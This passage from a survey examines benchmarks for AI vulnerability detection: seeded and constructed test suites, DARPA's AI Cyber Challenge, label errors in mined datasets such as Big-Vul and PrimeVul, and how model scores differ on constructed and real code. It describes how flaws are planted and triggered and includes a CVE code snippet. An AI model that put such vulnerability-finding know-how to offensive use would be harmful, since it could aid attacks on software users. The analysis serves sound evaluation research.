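| Buffer overflow | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Advanced memory corruption | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Advanced memory corruption | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
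| The same, corrected | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| The same, corrected | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

Glazunov and Brand report an improvement of up to twentyfold on the original results, from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflows. That comparison combines the effects of tools and extra attempts, which the table shows separately. On buffer overflows, tools made most of the difference, since GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 in a single attempt with them and only 0.20 in twenty attempts without them. On advanced memory corruption, tools helped a good deal over twenty attempts but hardly at all in a single attempt.

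How the tests detected memory errors also affected the scores. The no-tools figures for memory corruption come from tests to which Glazunov and Brand added a sanitizer, which catches memory errors that might not crash the program. This change alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single attempt from 0.16 to 0.32.

The corrected rows account for a fault in the generated programs. Many contained a helper function that stopped the program whenever it met an unexpected character, so a model could cause a "crash" by supplying such a character, without finding the intended flaw. When Glazunov and Brand removed this check, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55 and its lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro disappeared. The fault appeared in many tests because one generator had produced them all. Random generation protects against memorized answers, but a fault in the template can spread through the whole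 set.

The tests also differ greatly from real security work. Glazunov and Brand point out that every program has a bug that the model can reach through the command line. In a large system, much of the work is deciding where to look and what an attacker could control, so the tests don't show whether a model can find flaws in real software. Glazunov and Brand thought language models still needed substantial progress before they could help researchers much in their daily work. But Willison (2024) reported that by the start of November 2024 Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, which was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, had found a previously unreported memory flaw in the database SQLite.

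### Inserting flaws into real programs

Seeding, or inserting a flaw into an existing program, adds the size that small constructed programs lack. IARPA's *STONESOUP Phase 3 Test Generation Report* (2014) explains how its test team produced thousands of seeded programs automatically:

1. The team chose open-source programs and wrote ten ordinary inputs for each. For the database PostgreSQL, these included creating a table and deleting a row.
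2. It recorded which functions ran on each input, kept those that ran on all ten, and picked ten of them as places to insert a flaw.
3. It wrote 98 snippets of flawed C code covering 56 CWE types. Each came with three harmless inputs and two that triggered the flaw.
4. A tool inserted a snippet at one of the chosen places, with code to read outside data and three complications to make the flaw harder to follow. One complication affected the order in which instructions ran, another the path of the data, and the third the data's type.
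5. An automated system ran each finished program on ten harmless combinations of inputs and two harmful ones, and checked that it behaved as expected.

The parts could be combined in 184,800 ways for each C snippet, or about 18 million ways in all. The team drew an even sample from these combinations. In one case that NIST lists, the image editor Gimp receives data through a network socket and passes it on through a function's return value.

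This procedure produced the precisely marked root causes and trigger points that VulDetectBench used. The complications also let a tester vary the distance between a root cause and its trigger point. But most of that distance is within the inserted code, so a host program of 700,000 lines adds little that a tool needs to analyze, although it does add more code to search.

The inserted code also has regular features that a model could learn. Each of the 98 snippets appears in an average of about 47 of the 4,582 C cases. IARPA's report notes that the socket code turned any program into a server, which is unusual behaviour for a program such as an image editor. The flaws are also unusually easy to reach, because they are in functions that run on all ten test inputs. This suited STONESOUP, which was testing tools that neutralize flaws while a program runs, but a flaw in mature software may survive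 for years because few inputs reach it.

LAVA, a system that Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues presented in 2016, connects the flaw more closely to the host program. It runs the program on a sample input and tracks where each byte of the input goes. It then looks for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses, and adds code that causes an out-of-bounds memory access when those bytes have a particular value. Each flaw therefore depends on the program's input and comes with an input that triggers it. But the comparison with an arbitrary value is a regular pattern, so a tool good at solving such comparisons could do well on LAVA without being good at finding ordinary flaws.

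### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, used code seeded with flaws. Entrants built systems to find and repair flaws without human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final, in which seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model credit.

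The scored part of the final had 63 planted vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java, in projects of 16,000 to 4.9 million lines. The organisers made most of them by hand, basing them on past vulnerabilities, so that models could not recall the answers from training. They also included a few genuine flaws. Some tasks covered a whole project, while others concerned a recent change to the code, which narrowed the search. An input that triggered a vulnerability earned up to two points and a patch up to six, with less for late submissions and a penalty for inaccurate ones. The organisers tested patches against every team's triggering inputs.

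In the August 2024 semifinal, the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, and also found one real bug in SQLite, according to DARPA (2024). In the final a year later, they found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The share found rose from 37% to 86%, and the share patched from 25% to 68%. Axios gave lower figures for the final, 77% and 61%, because DARPA had at first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number. All these percentages combine every team's results, so no single system necessarily did as well.

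The systems also found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with patches for 11, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12. These finds are the best evidence that the systems' abilities carried over to ordinary flaws, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many such flaws the systems missed.

The 86% overstates what AI added, because many of the planted flaws could be found without it. Zhang and colleagues ran a conventional fuzzer, which tries huge numbers of altered inputs, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The organisers had made some of the C flaws easy to find because they wanted to test patching. The competitors' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of that advantage to language models.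 Some of these 22 flaws needed an input in a complex format, such as a PDF with an embedded form, or lay behind an indirect function call. These difficulties are more realistic than STONESOUP's standard complications.

Some of the planted flaws still looked artificial. A few were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", which a system could fix by deleting them. Five were the same mistake at different places in one function, and some systems that recognised the pattern repaired all five together.

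The final ranking also depended heavily on reliability. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for the runner-up, Trail of Bits, whose system had stopped working after the third of seven phases. The third-placed system stopped after the fourth. The scores are therefore a poor measure of which team had the better method for finding flaws, and an even worse measure of which language model was best.

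Patches were hard to judge even when the organisers knew exactly which flaws they had planted. Zhang and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an input that triggered each flaw and asked it for a patch. Human reviewers found that 20 of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause. One made an image decoder produce the wrong colours at the edges of a picture, which the project's tests did not catch.

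### The case for constructed tests

Despite these faults, constructed and seeded tests have some advantages over collections of real flaws. One is that they let testers change a single feature at a time. Black describes a set of 291 small C programs by Kendra Kratkiewicz of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, each in four versions. One version stays within its buffer, and the others go just outside, moderately outside and far outside it. If a tool catches the large overflows and misses the small ones, the tester knows that the size of the overflow made the difference. Two real vulnerabilities usually differ in many ways at once, so a difference in results is much harder to explain.

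Defenders of this approach also argue that only constructed programs have certain answers. Researchers who work from an old vulnerability report often have to infer which lines were at fault. Bhatt and colleagues generated each test together with its solution, so they could guarantee that it was solvable. Glazunov and Brand criticized such tests as unrealistic, but they also wanted benchmarks that a program could check with complete certainty.

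A test-maker who plants a flaw knows that it is there but does not know that the rest of the code is safe. NIST had to correct about a dozen systematic problems in Juliet, and its staff noticed unintended weaknesses in a hand-written suite donated by Toyota. This uncertainty matters even more in seeded code, where a warning that matches no planted flaw may still be correct. The AI Cyber Challenge, for example, had 25 vulnerabilities that were not planted.

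The argument about controlled comparison is stronger. It is useful to know that a model handles the base programs in Juliet but fails when the data passes through another function, even if the programs look unrealistic. But the test-maker decides how often each difficulty appears, so the overall percentage is a poor guide to how many flaws the model would find in ordinary software. Studies that score the same models on constructed and real code can directly test how well results on one predict results on the other.

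## Real code labelled from its security fixes

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in ordinary software, so researchers who test on it, rather than on code with planted flaws, usually infer the labels from developers' fixes for reported vulnerabilities. These "mined" datasets contain flaws that real programmers introduced, and a script can collect thousands of them with little effort. But many of the labels are wrong, with estimates of the share of incorrect "vulnerable" labels ranging from 20% to 76% in Devign and Big-Vul, two of the most widely used datasets.

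### From a vulnerability report to a label

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, describe the usual procedure, which produced Big-Vul, DiverseVul and several other sets:

1. Take a reported vulnerability, for example a CVE record in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), and find the commit that fixed it. A commit is a saved set of changes in a project's history.
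2. List the functions that the commit changed.
3. Take each of these functions as it stood just before the commit, and label it vulnerable.
4. Label the repaired versions safe, along with functions that the commit left alone.

When the fix is small, this works well. *TOSSS* gives an example from MiniUPnP, a piece of networking software. The fix for CVE-2019-12111 added one condition to a function that copies an internet address:

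```c
/* before the fix: labelled vulnerable */
if (dest != src)
    memcpy(dest, src, sizeof(struct in6_addr));

/* after the fix: labelled safe */
if (dest != src && src != NULL)
    memcpy(dest, src, sizeof(struct in6_addr));
```

The old version crashes if `src` is a null pointer, and the new one checks for that first.

Devign first searched commit messages for security-related words, then had people check the commits. Other researchers have automated the whole process. *VulnLLMEval* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2024) extracted 307 Linux kernel vulnerabilities from fixing commits and cited as an advantage that no security expert had to label them.

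### Where the labels go wrong

The first step can pick the wrong commit. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) found that Big-Vul links most of its reports for Chromium to the wrong commits. Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, supplies 36% of the dataset's vulnerable functions. Keyword searches can also pick the wrong commit, since a commit message that contains the word "memory" may not concern a memory error.

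Even the right commit often changes code that was never flawed. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a fix to the compression library zstd that changed four functions, all of which Big-Vul labels vulnerable. Only one of the changes affected how the program ran. The other three added logging calls for debugging. In other cases, the repair itself requires the extra changes. If a developer adds a buffer-size parameter to a function, every function that calls it has to change too.

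"Safe" labels are also unreliable, because they mean only that nobody had reported a flaw. Croft and colleagues found functions in Big-Vul that appear both as safe and as vulnerable, because someone later discovered a flaw that was already there. Zhang and Chen compared Big-Vul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, ignoring comments and spacing, and found that 10% of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable also appear with a safe label. Most of these conflicts are between datasets, so they matter most to researchers who merge datasets.

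Duplicates cause a different problem, because a model can get a test function right by remembering it from the training data. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in Big-Vul were exact copies of training functions, compared with 18.9% in CVEfixes and only 0.6% in Devign. Croft and colleagues measured the effect on scores by training LineVul, a model that classifies functions, and then removing test functions that had near-copies in the training set. Its score barely changed on Big-Vul and fell by 14% on Devign. It fell by 82% on D2A, a set labelled from a static analyser's warnings, because each distinct function there had an average of 57 duplicates.

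### How many labels are right

Four audits have checked whether functions labelled vulnerable really are. In three of them, researchers read a random sample of functions along with their fixes and vulnerability reports. The checks for one of these three, *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024), took more than 150 hours. The table gives the share of labels that each audit upheld.

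| Audit | Functions per dataset | Devign | Big-Vul | DiverseVul | PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croft and colleagues | 70 | 80% | 54% | – | – |
| Ding and colleagues | 50 | 24% | 25% | 60% | 86–92% |
| Risse and colleagues | 100 | 47% | 39% | 65% | – |
| Zhang and Chen | all | – | 40% | 56% | 92% |

Ding and colleagues took their figures for Big-Vul and DiverseVul from an earlier check by DiverseVul's makers.

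The gap between 80% and 24% for the accuracy of Devign's labels is too wide to come from sampling. Croft and colleagues, who reported the 80%, checked whether the changed lines were relevant to the reported flaw and counted doubtful cases as correct. Ding and colleagues, who reported the 24%, rejected a label if the flaw was spread over several functions, and judged that many of Devign's commits did not fix a vulnerability. Risse and colleagues suggest that the 80% is high partly because it includes safe functions, but they seem to have misread the study, because Croft and colleagues say they checked only functions labelled vulnerable.

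Experts also disagree about individual functions. Zhang and Chen compared the human judgements of Croft and colleagues with those of Risse and colleagues on 70 Big-Vul functions that both teams had examined. The judgements matched on 77% of them.

Zhang and Chen's own audit is the largest, covering all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in three datasets. They had an agent, Claude Opus 5.0, rebuild each program as it was before and after the fix and try to trigger the flaw. The agent confirmed a label only if running the code produced a fault it could trace to the labelled function. To reject a label, it had to show that the disputed code ran under attack without a fault and explain from the source code why the label was wrong. It left 22% of cases undecided, so the 40% of Big-Vul labels found correct is a minimum. If every undecided or unmeasured label were correct, the share would be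 57% for Big-Vul and 89% for DiverseVul.

Two of the researchers judged 581 of the agent's cases without seeing its decisions, and agreed with at least 90% of those decisions in every group. The agent also agreed with Risse and colleagues about as often as the two human studies agreed with each other. A confirmed label means only that the function had some defect, which may not be the one in the CVE record or one that an attacker could reach.

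Wrong labels inflate scores because a model can learn to predict them. Zhang and Chen took a LineVul model trained on Big-Vul's original labels and scored it again after correcting the test set. Its precision fell from 91% to 47%, and its F1 from 0.86 to 0.59. About a quarter of the loss in F1 came from other changes to the test set, such as dropping undecided functions. The rest came from functions that were wrongly labelled vulnerable and that the model had also flagged. The model had apparently learned to recognize code that security commits tend to change, whether or not that code was vulnerable.

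### PrimeVul's stricter rules

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to try to fix these problems without checking every function by hand. They merged Big-Vul, DiverseVul and two similar sets, but left out Devign because so many of its commits were unrelated to security. They then kept a "vulnerable" label only if the function was the only one the commit changed, or if the NVD's description named either the function or a file in which it was the only function changed. In samples of 50, 86% of the labels were correct under the first rule and 92% under the second.

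PrimeVul excludes copies that differ only in spacing, and it is split by date. The oldest 80% of the code is in the training set and the newest 10% is in the test set, so no model trains on newer code than it is tested on. The dataset contains 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones. Its strict labelling rules favour simple repairs. A flaw whose fix spans several functions usually fails both, so PrimeVul probably has too few vulnerabilities that depend on how functions interact.

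In the paper's best-known result, StarCoder2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on Big-Vul and scored an F1 of 68.26% on Big-Vul but only 3.09% on PrimeVul. When Ding and colleagues trained it on PrimeVul instead, its F1 on PrimeVul was 18.05%.

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | Big-Vul | 68.26% |
| Big-Vul | PrimeVul | 3.09% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.05% |

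The fall from 68% to 18% is the fairer comparison, because in both cases the training and test data came from the same set. Part of that fall occurs because F1 drops as flaws become rarer, and flawed functions make up only 2.7% of PrimeVul's test set, compared with about 5.8% of Big-Vul. This difference alone would have lowered StarCoder2's F1 to about 56% if its recall and false-positive rate had stayed the same. The remaining 38 points reflect cleaner labels, fewer copies and newer test code, which changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

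The model scored only 3% because it flagged very few functions. Flagging every function in the test set would have scored 5%. The model's accuracy was 97.09%, slightly below the 97.3% it would have reached by calling every function safe.

PrimeVul also includes pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which share at least 80% of their text. A model gets credit for a pair only if it flags the vulnerable function and clears the repaired one. This makes the test much harder to pass by recognizing the general look of risky code.

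### Whether one function is enough

In all these datasets, the task is to decide whether a single function is vulnerable, as it is in 88% of the 81 papers on machine-learning detection that Risse and colleagues surveyed. They argue that this usually can't be decided from the function alone. In the MiniUPnP example, the old code is dangerous only if a caller can pass it a null pointer, and it would be harmless if every caller checked first.

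To find out how common this is, Risse and colleagues checked whether the 151 functions they had confirmed as vulnerable could be identified as such from their own code, and none could. Nearly all the vulnerabilities depended on what another function did or on the values a caller might pass in. The researchers then took 90 functions labelled safe, tried to invent a context that would make each one vulnerable, and succeeded with 82.

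Models may score well on functions that don't contain the answer by relying on cues such as word frequency. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word appeared in a function. It reached an F1 of 86% on Big-Vul, where the best published result was 96%, and 62% on Devign, where the best was 68%. On DiverseVul it reached only 11%, against a best of 48%, so not every dataset is as easy to exploit.

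The finding on context is persuasive as a claim about certainty but weaker as a claim that the task is meaningless, because a reviewer who sees an unchecked pointer has good reason to be suspicious without reading the callers. *TOSSS* also provides evidence that a function's text carries some information. It shows a model both versions of a function and asks it to choose one. With no mention of security in the instructions, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each chose the repaired version in 86% to 87% of 500 C and C++ pairs. Asking for the more secure version raised their scores by at most two points. However, the models may only be recognizing that one version has an extra check, which is a good clue to which came later but little evidence of whether an attacker could have used the flaw.

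### Labels for statements, with added context

Ahmed, Harzevili and colleagues (2025) built *SecVulEval* to supply the missing context. It has 25,440 C and C++ functions linked to 5,867 CVEs, and marks which statements each fix changed. If a commit changed several functions in a file, they kept only those that the CVE record or the commit message named. GPT-4.1 listed the outside definitions needed to understand the flaw in each vulnerable function, such as the functions it calls and the data types it uses. A manual check of 100 cases found these lists about 83% accurate.

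Ahmed and colleagues tested five models on 300 functions. The models could request outside definitions up to three times before giving a verdict. People then checked whether each answer pointed to the right statements for the right reason. They were fairly lenient, accepting answers that included up to two unrelated statements or marked only the place where the flaw took effect.

| Model | F1, whole function | F1, right statements and reason |
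|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.89% | 23.83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.25% | 22.38% |
| Codestral 22B | 46.61% | 15.31% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 35.20% | 13.57% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 45.71% | 7.14% |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models often flag a function without finding the real flaw. About 120 of the 300 functions were vulnerable, so flagging every function would have given an F1 of 57%, higher than any model's score on whole functions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's precision and recall imply that it flagged 76% of the vulnerable functions and about 69% of the safe ones. These rates are so close that many of its correct verdicts were probably luck, and the statement scores are a better guide to what the models could do.

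The models were also poor at asking for the right context. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, but it requested only 37% of the relevant outside functions and 41% of the type definitions. The flaws it caught were typically in shorter functions (33 lines) than the flaws it missed (71 lines).

### Newer models on before-and-after pairs

Much stronger models still do badly on PrimeVul's pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, showed seven models each function on its own, three times, and took the majority verdict. They used 200 pairs from PrimeVul and a larger set of 1,000 that they pooled from PrimeVul and other sources. These are the results for five of the models:

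| Model | PrimeVul: both right | Pooled: both right | Pooled: both wrong | Pooled: both flagged | Pooled: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 18% | 25% | 4% | 53% | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 17% | 17% | 5% | 67% | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17% | 21% | 11% | 44% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9% | 18% | 2% | 53% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 11% | 2% | 82% | 0.67 |

Qwen3 8B, a small open model, surprisingly ranks ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 because it gave different answers to the two versions more often. A model that does this at random will get some pairs right and about as many exactly backwards. When Claude Opus 4.8 gave different answers on the pooled set, it had them the right way round about 90% of the time, against 65% for Qwen3, but it gave the same answer to both versions in four pairs out of five.

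Ding and colleagues had earlier reported that GPT-4 got 13% of PrimeVul's pairs right, and described this as no better than guessing, which scored 23%. But guessing also reverses about a quarter of the pairs (calling the vulnerable version safe and the fixed version vulnerable), while GPT-4 reversed only 8%. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones, so that guessing averages zero however often it answers "vulnerable". By this measure GPT-4 did slightly better than chance. So did the newer models, though the scores of 37 of the 68 models they tested on the pooled set could not be distinguished from zero.

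F1 is a poor measure of whether a model can tell vulnerable code from its fixed version. Across 42 combinations of model and dataset, F1 closely followed how often a model flagged both versions (a rank correlation of 0.86) and had almost no relation to how many pairs the model got right (0.16). GPT-5.2's F1 of 0.67 on the pooled set is what a model would get on balanced data by flagging everything.

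Some of the failures may be due to the benchmark. If a function has a second flaw that the commit didn't repair, a model that flags both versions is right but is marked wrong. Zhang and Chen found a DiverseVul function with an overflow both before and after its fix. The models also had no access to the rest of the program, so these scores are weak evidence of how an agent that can open other files would perform. PrimeVul can support that kind of test because its records identify the original commits. *AEGIS* (2026) used those links to restore each function's repository. The software around the model can also matter. *MetaVul* (2026) reports more correct PrimeVul pairs from GPT-4o than from earlier systems built on the same model.

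Comparisons between papers need some care because the papers don't always use the same pairs. Ding and colleagues list 564 pairs in the test set, while *AEGIS* used 435.

### Rare flaws and false alarms

Devign and SecVulEval are not far from balanced, with 46% and 43% of their functions labelled vulnerable. In ordinary software the share is far lower, and precision falls with it. This happens even to a fairly good tool, such as one with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% that checks 10,000 functions:

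| Share of functions that are flawed | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 990 | 8% |

In the second row, a developer would have to review about eleven false alarms for every real flaw. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be right.

Real tools can be much worse than this one. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reports that GPTLens, a detector built on a language model, caught 78% of the vulnerable functions in the paper's PrimeVul test but also flagged 75% of the safe ones. If 2.7% of functions were flawed, as in PrimeVul's full test set, GPTLens's precision would be 2.8%, about what a developer would get by picking functions at random.

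Ding and colleagues proposed a score that takes this into account. They set a detector's threshold so that it flags at most 0.5% of safe functions, then measure what share of vulnerable ones it misses. StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul, missed 90%.

A detector flags code when its estimated probability of a flaw passes a threshold. Many researchers leave the threshold at 0.5, which can be a poor choice when flaws are rare and the model seldom gives high probabilities. In *VulnBench*, Norton, Eyers and Liesaputra (2026) ran five older code models on eight datasets, mostly of C and C++, and found that choosing a better threshold raised F1 by up to 54% without changing the model. A paper can therefore report a large improvement over a rival just by tuning its own threshold and leaving the rival's at the default.

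On Zhang and Chen's corrected and merged data, CodeT5 had an F1 of 0.42 and LineVul only 0.25, but these scores are hard to compare because the researchers tuned CodeT5's threshold and left LineVul's at 0.5. CodeT5 also scored higher on a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, so it is probably the better detector, though perhaps by less than the F1 scores suggest.

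## Comparing scores on constructed and real code

Language models usually score lower on real code than on constructed code, but the published comparisons can't show how much of the gap comes from the code's origin. The main evidence comes from three studies that tested the same models on both. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Detecting Security Vulnerabilities* (Khare, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) uses five existing datasets, two of them taken from real projects. *How Far Have We Gone in Vulnerability Detection Using Large Language Models* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces VulBench, which combines problems from hacking competitions with bugs from real programs. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduces SecLLMHolmes, which contains hand-written programs, edited versions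 of those programs, and recent real vulnerabilities.

### The size of the gap

Khare and colleagues tested 16 models on 1,000 items from each of five datasets, half flawed and half safe, so guessing would score 50%. They later revised the study to include models from 2024. Three datasets are constructed: the Java and C/C++ parts of Juliet, and a Java suite from OWASP, a non-profit that works on web security. The other two contain real Java and C/C++ functions from CVEfixes, whose labels come from security fixes. The table shows the best accuracy on each dataset and the scores of two of the models, with whichever of three prompts worked best.

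| Dataset | Origin | Best accuracy | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, Java | Constructed | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Juliet, Java | Constructed | 76% | 71% | 52% |
| Juliet, C/C++ | Constructed | 65% | 65% | 54% |
| CVEfixes, Java | Real | 57% | 56% | 53% |
| CVEfixes, C/C++ | Real | 56% | 55% | 55% |

The best scores average 67% on constructed code and 56.5% on real code, a gap of 10.5 points. Guessing would score 50%, so the best models are 17 points above chance on constructed code and only 6.5 points above it on real code. A different model came first on each dataset, so these averages don't describe any one model. Qwen 2.5 14B has a gap of about 9 points. Llama 3.1 8B has no gap, because it did little better than guessing on everything.

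The two constructed Java sets differ by 16 points, which is more than the average gap between constructed and real code. OWASP's best score is only three points above the best on real Java. Whether a test is constructed is therefore a poor predictor of how hard it is.

VulBench has 108 competition programs and 347 real bugs. The real bugs come from Devign, Big-Vul, D2A and MAGMA, a collection made for testing fuzzers. Competitors usually receive only a compiled program, so Gao and colleagues used a decompiler to turn the machine code back into something like C. These are GPT-4's results when the prompt included five worked examples:

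| | Competition code | Real code |
|---|---|---|
| F1, flawed or not | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Precision | 36% | 51% |
| Recall | 75% | 11% |
| F1, type of flaw | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Approximate share of functions that are flawed | 17% | 45% |
| F1 from flagging every function | 0.29 | 0.62 |

The last two rows are estimates. Some of the weaker models flagged nearly every function, so their precision is close to the share of functions that are flawed.

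F1 is a poor basis for comparing the two halves because flawed functions are much more common in the real half. GPT-4's precision and recall imply that on competition code it flagged 75% of the flawed functions and roughly 28% of the safe ones (the false-positive rate). On real code, those figures were 11% and roughly 9%. GPT-4 could therefore tell flawed functions from safe ones fairly well on competition code but hardly at all on real code, so the decline is not just an effect of the higher share of flawed functions.

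The ranking of models also changed. GPT-4 had a higher F1 than CodeXGLUE, an older trained classifier, on competition code (0.48 to 0.38) but a lower one on real code (0.18 to 0.43). This is weak evidence that CodeXGLUE was better at real code, because it was trained on Devign, one of the sources of the real code. Llama 2 7B also scored higher than GPT-4 on real code, with an F1 of 0.57, but it did so by flagging most of the functions, and its precision was about what random flagging would give.

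SecLLMHolmes has 48 hand-written programs, 24 with flaws and 24 repaired versions of them, at three levels of difficulty. An easy program is a single function of under 30 lines. A medium one is longer, with different library functions and more than one user input. A hard one has several functions that are safe individually but unsafe together. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 16 at each level, from whichever prompt did best.

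| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| PaLM 2 (chat version) | 15 | 12 | 13 |
| Code Llama 34B | 11 | 11 | 10 |

The real-code part has 15 vulnerabilities from 2023, each shown before and after its fix. Ullah and colleagues give no overall accuracy for this part, but they report that every model got several cases wrong and that models often labeled the fixed version vulnerable.

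The best prompt also depended on the code's origin. On the hand-written programs, GPT-4 got 27 of 48 right when asked a plain question and 43 when the prompt included worked examples of the same type of flaw. On real code, worked examples didn't help. Ullah and colleagues suggest that the models could not apply what the examples showed to a different codebase. If so, a team that tuned its prompts on constructed code could choose the wrong prompt for real code.

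### What else differed

Origin was not the only thing that changed between the two halves of any of these tests.

| | Khare and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Ullah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | At most 2,048 tokens in both | Competition programs are shorter | Constructed: easy items under 30 lines. Real: 117 to 757 lines |
| Form of the code | Test programs against single functions | Decompiled code against mostly source code | C and Python against C |
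| Types of flaw | Same list of 25, in unmatched proportions | Five against up to nine per dataset | Eight against four |
| Labels on real code | Inferred from fixes | Partly checked by people | Reported CVEs, each with a written explanation |
| Age | Both already public | Both already public | Real flaws newer than the models' training data |

Wrong labels could account for much of the gap in the first study. Suppose a model correctly classifies 67% of both flawed and safe functions, and 40% of the "vulnerable" labels in the real dataset are wrong, which is plausible given audits of similar datasets. Its measured accuracy would fall to 60% even if the real code were no harder, and that drop is about two-thirds of the 10.5-point gap. Wrong labels are a less likely explanation for the gap on VulBench, because Gao and colleagues used functions that people had checked in an earlier audit, although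 that audit was lenient about doubtful cases.

Khare and colleagues attribute the poor results on real C and C++ to missing context. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B did well on out-of-bounds reads and writes in real Java, where the mistake is usually a bad array index visible in the function. They scored below 53% on the same flaws in real C and C++, because whether the code was vulnerable often depended on data structures defined elsewhere. Juliet's C programs include such definitions.

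Gao and colleagues tested this explanation more directly by giving the models the other functions related to each MAGMA bug, and the scores hardly changed. They also hardly changed when the models saw decompiled code instead of the original source, so the form of the code probably doesn't explain the gap either. But these models did so badly on real code that they may have been unable to use any extra help. Context could still matter a great deal to a stronger model.

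The type of flaw can reverse the result. On SQL injection, where an attacker slips commands into a database query, GPT-3.5 scored 70% on real Java and seven of the 16 models passed 60%, but no model reached 60% on either constructed Java set. Khare and colleagues reported results for any flaw type with at least ten samples, so some of these figures may rest on few samples, but they are a reason not to assume that constructed code is always easier than real code.

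Some of the drop may come from changing datasets, even when both contain real code. Khare and colleagues trained LineVul, the function classifier, on Big-Vul and tested it on CVEfixes. Both datasets contain real code, yet its recall fell from 88% on Big-Vul to 1% on CVEfixes. Its accuracy on CVEfixes was 50%, the same as when they trained it on Juliet. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) found that four trained detectors, including LineVul, transferred poorly among Juliet and three sets of real code. This evidence applies most clearly to models trained on one dataset. General language models are trained on much more varied code, which may include the tests.

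Static analysers have also scored lower on real code than on constructed code. BinAbsInspector, which analyses compiled programs, had an F1 of 0.60 for naming the type of flaw in VulBench's competition programs, compared with 0.38 for GPT-4, but scored only 0.01 on the real programs in MAGMA. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2024), which used only Juliet's Java programs, cites earlier work in which static tools did much worse on real code, and warns that its own results may not carry over.

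### Edits that should not change the answer

SecLLMHolmes also includes 150 edited programs, which allow a cleaner comparison because each differs from its original in one known way. Ullah and colleagues made 84 of them with trivial edits, such as renaming a function, adding blank space or inserting code that never runs. They made the other 66 with misleading edits, such as naming a flawed function "non_vulnerable" or calling a dangerous library function in a safe way. None of the edits changes whether the program is vulnerable.

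The paper reports that the edits led to wrong answers in 26% of cases for PaLM 2 and 17% for GPT-4. The effect varied greatly with the prompt and the edit. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 kept all its correct answers on the 84 trivial edits but lost ten on the 66 misleading ones. Five of those ten involved programs that called a real safety function in a way that gave no protection. Over all three prompts, the published counts for GPT-4 add up to 30 lost answers in 450 tests, or 7%, so the 17% must come from a different method of counting.

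A model can also seem robust because it gives the same answer regardless of the code. When asked a plain question, Code Llama 34B lost no correct answers on the trivial edits, but in repeated tests with that question it had called both the flawed and the repaired versions vulnerable every time. The misleading name did affect it. When the unsafe function was called "non_vulnerable", the model lost nine correct answers out of 12.

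These edits show that names alone can change a model's verdict. Names also differ between constructed and real code, so they could contribute to the gap in scores. But Ullah and colleagues edited only their hand-written programs, so the experiment doesn't show how much names matter in real projects.

### Newer models

The 2023 scores are far out of date. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), agents received reports of 344 real vulnerabilities in two browser engines and the Linux kernel, and had to produce working PoCs. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 succeeded on 58%. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but this is a very large advance over GPT-4, which could barely tell flawed from safe functions in the real-code half of VulBench.

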